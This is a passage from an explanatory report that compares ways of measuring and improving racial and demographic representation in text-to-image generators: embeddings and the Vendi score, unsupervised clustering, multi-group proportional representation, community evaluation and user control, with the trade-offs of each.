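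The last column shows a risk of using embeddings. If the embedding comes from a perfect race classifier, it treats faces from the same group as identical, and the difference between A and B disappears. Real embeddings are less extreme, but they still have categories of their own. When Friedman and Dieng analysed cat photographs with a standard embedding, the main components corresponded to particular breeds, whereas with raw pixels they corresponded to brightness and colour. Setting the similarity between groups to 0, as in the example, has a similar flaw because it assumes that people of different races have nothing in common.

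The choice of embedding also affects how closely the score matches human judgement. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) asked people which of two sets of pictures was more diverse. The Vendi score agreed with them best when it used embeddings of the images alone, rather than ones that also included text. But people's idea of diversity may depend on race, so an embedding that matches their judgement isn't necessarily free of racial categories.

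Real photographs could supply a target for variety. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) compared generated pictures with real ones using four embeddings, and the real pictures were at least as varied under all four. This fits the results for SDXL-Div, which learned from photographs of real people.

Developers can also raise the Vendi score while the model is generating a picture. Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues (2024) did this for household objects in *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance*. Their software pushed the new picture away from earlier ones at regular intervals during noise removal. Coverage of the variety in real photographs rose from 0.34 to 0.47, but the share of realistic pictures fell from 0.41 to 0.35, and the pictures matched their prompts less well. Adding a second push, towards two real photographs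 of the object, raised coverage to 0.49 and brought the share of realistic pictures back up to 0.42.

To use this method on images of people, someone would have to choose those real photographs, and a narrow choice could create a new type. The method also doesn't control what varies. Unless developers cropped the pictures first, a generator could raise its score by varying hats and backgrounds while the faces stayed much the same. This is a good reason to combine a reward for variation with some control over who appears, as d'Audiffret and colleagues did.

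### Letting software find the groups

In *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Korada, Lolla and Biswas (2025) tried to balance a generator without naming any groups. Their method starts by generating 2,000 pictures from one prompt and sorting their embeddings into clusters. It picks the number of clusters that gives the clearest separation, then divides large clusters further. As the model generates new pictures, the method steers each batch towards a more even spread over the clusters, with less weight on the smaller subdivisions.

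With two clusters, the software divided people by gender. The discrepancy from equal shares fell from 0.317 to 0.009, a better result than several methods designed to balance gender achieved. With five clusters, it produced something close to a list of races, although nobody had given it one. One cluster was mostly men, another contained people with darker skin, and a third contained people with what the researchers call "Asian facial features". The other two were more mixed.

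These are the sort of race-like groups that *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* warned about. The method drops the developers' fixed list, but it looks for well-separated groups, so it tends to find people who differ clearly from one another. The software measures how near each picture is to every cluster's centre and averages these measurements over the batch, so an ambiguous face can count towards several clusters. This is less typological than Shen's single targets.

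Racial discrepancy fell moderately, from 0.387 to 0.237, compared with 0.188 for a method that used labelled examples. Image quality, measured by FID, worsened from 72 to 87. To calculate the discrepancy, the researchers still had to classify the faces as white, Black, Indian or Asian. Their method also can't balance people the original model never produces, because it has no pictures of them to cluster.

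### Many overlapping groups

Fairness objectives that balance one attribute at a time can leave combinations unbalanced. A generator might show equal numbers of men and women, and of Black and white people, while making every Black person a man. Counting the images in every combination soon becomes impossible, since 27 yes-or-no attributes produce about 134 million combinations.

Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) offer a way around this in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*. They compare the generated pictures, G, with a reference set, R, and look for the largest difference that a chosen collection C of rules can detect:

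MPR = max over c in C of |average of c over G − average of c over R|

A rule might score each man +1 and everyone else −1. If 70 per cent of the generated people are men, their average score is 0.4, compared with 0 for a reference that is half men. More complex rules can pick out a combination such as older Black women. During fine-tuning, the software finds the rule with the largest difference between the two averages and adjusts the model to reduce it. It keeps earlier rules in memory so that fixing age doesn't undo the progress on gender.

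This improved the score for gender, age and race together from 1.89 to 0.25, averaged over occupations such as chef and nurse. ITI-GEN reached 0.44, and Fair Diffusion, which the team had set to balance only gender, reached 1.32. The retrained model's pictures matched their prompts almost as well as the original model's.

Developers can easily change the method's target by swapping the reference set. Jung and colleagues show this with a prompt for a programmer of ENIAC, an early computer whose six main programmers were women. Stable Diffusion scored 0.40 against an equal mix and 0.69 against the top 100 Google image results. Those two scores imply that about 35 per cent of the people in the Google results counted as men, so even the historical reference did not closely match the actual programmers.

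As tested, the objective still used race. The default reference was FairFace, and classifiers trained on FairFace labelled the generated people. The objective could also compare embeddings directly, without labels, but the researchers preferred labels because they are less noisy. If the rules applied to embeddings were all linear, the score would depend only on the average embeddings of the generated and reference sets. A generator that repeated one face whose embedding matched the reference average would then score perfectly, a result similar to Galton's composites. More complex rules could detect the repetition.

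### Asking the people in the pictures

All of these methods rely on developers knowing what a good set of pictures looks like. *Position* argues that affected communities should help decide which traits matter. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Rida Qadri and colleagues had already asked people from Bangladesh, India and Pakistan to assess generated pictures of South Asian life.

The participants objected that the models failed to recognise some cultural subjects, treated India as the default for all of South Asia, and relied on outsiders' clichés that made places look poor or exotic. A racial count would miss these problems. FairFace has a single "Indian" category for South Asian faces, so a generator could meet a quota for that category while making all these mistakes.

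Some of the complaints concern the assumption, reflected in the pictures, that poverty is part of being South Asian. None of the numerical measures above would necessarily detect that. A generator could balance skin tones, or score well for variety, and still show darker-skinned people in poorer homes.

Community evaluation has limits too. It is slow, and a small group of participants may disagree with each other or speak mainly for the better-off members of their community. Participants can also hold essentialist views of their own group. Their criticisms are hard to turn into a training loss, because "this looks like an outsider's view of Lahore" isn't something software can calculate. The approach seems most useful for deciding what to measure and for checking the pictures afterwards.

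### Asking the user

A system could also let users choose the mix of people in its images. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) criticises existing methods for using fixed templates, hard-coded categories and balancing rules that assume a single idea of fair representation. It leaves the target open instead of presenting one as correct. A teacher in Lagos and an advertiser in Oslo could then ask the same generator for different groups of people.

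Replacing racial categories is technically possible. The method of d'Audiffret and colleagues takes its groups from written descriptions, so the categories can change with the purpose. The researchers steered one model towards red-haired people, although its training photographs had no label for red hair.

Users who choose the target don't necessarily control what the pictures show. Stable Diffusion rarely draws male nurses, and the method had trouble producing them even when asked. In another test, changing the share of people with glasses also changed the share of women. And if a user asks for equal numbers of "Asian" and "Black" people, the model still determines what the people in each group look like.

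Most people who type "a doctor" probably don't want to specify demographics first, so the system still needs a default, and someone at the company has to choose it. User control works best as a way to override that default. It would at least make the choice visible, unlike prompt revision that users can't see or turn off.

### How the options compare

Skin tone and the Vendi score do the most to avoid racial types, but neither ensures that the people missing from the pictures will appear. Multi-group training has the best results on representation but still depends on racial labels. A reasonable compromise would be to use perceived race to check who appears, and to reward variation during training so that members of each group don't look alike.

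| Option | Assumptions it can drop | What can bring them back | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | Fixed kinds, readable face, typical form | Cut-offs between tones; using facial features to correct for lighting | Misses discrimination unrelated to colour |
| Self-report | Readable face | A classifier trained on people's answers | Generated people can't answer |
| Vendi score | Fixed kinds, readable face, typical form | An embedding that sorts faces by race | May leave some groups out |
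| Automatic clusters | A fixed list of races | Clusters that resemble races | Lower image quality |
| Multi-group representation | None as tested; label-free versions are possible | Racial labels in the reference set | Depends on a good reference set |
| Community evaluation | Potentially all four | Participants' own stereotypes | Slow and hard to turn into a loss |
| User control | A single fixed list of groups | The model's idea of the user's words | Still needs a default |
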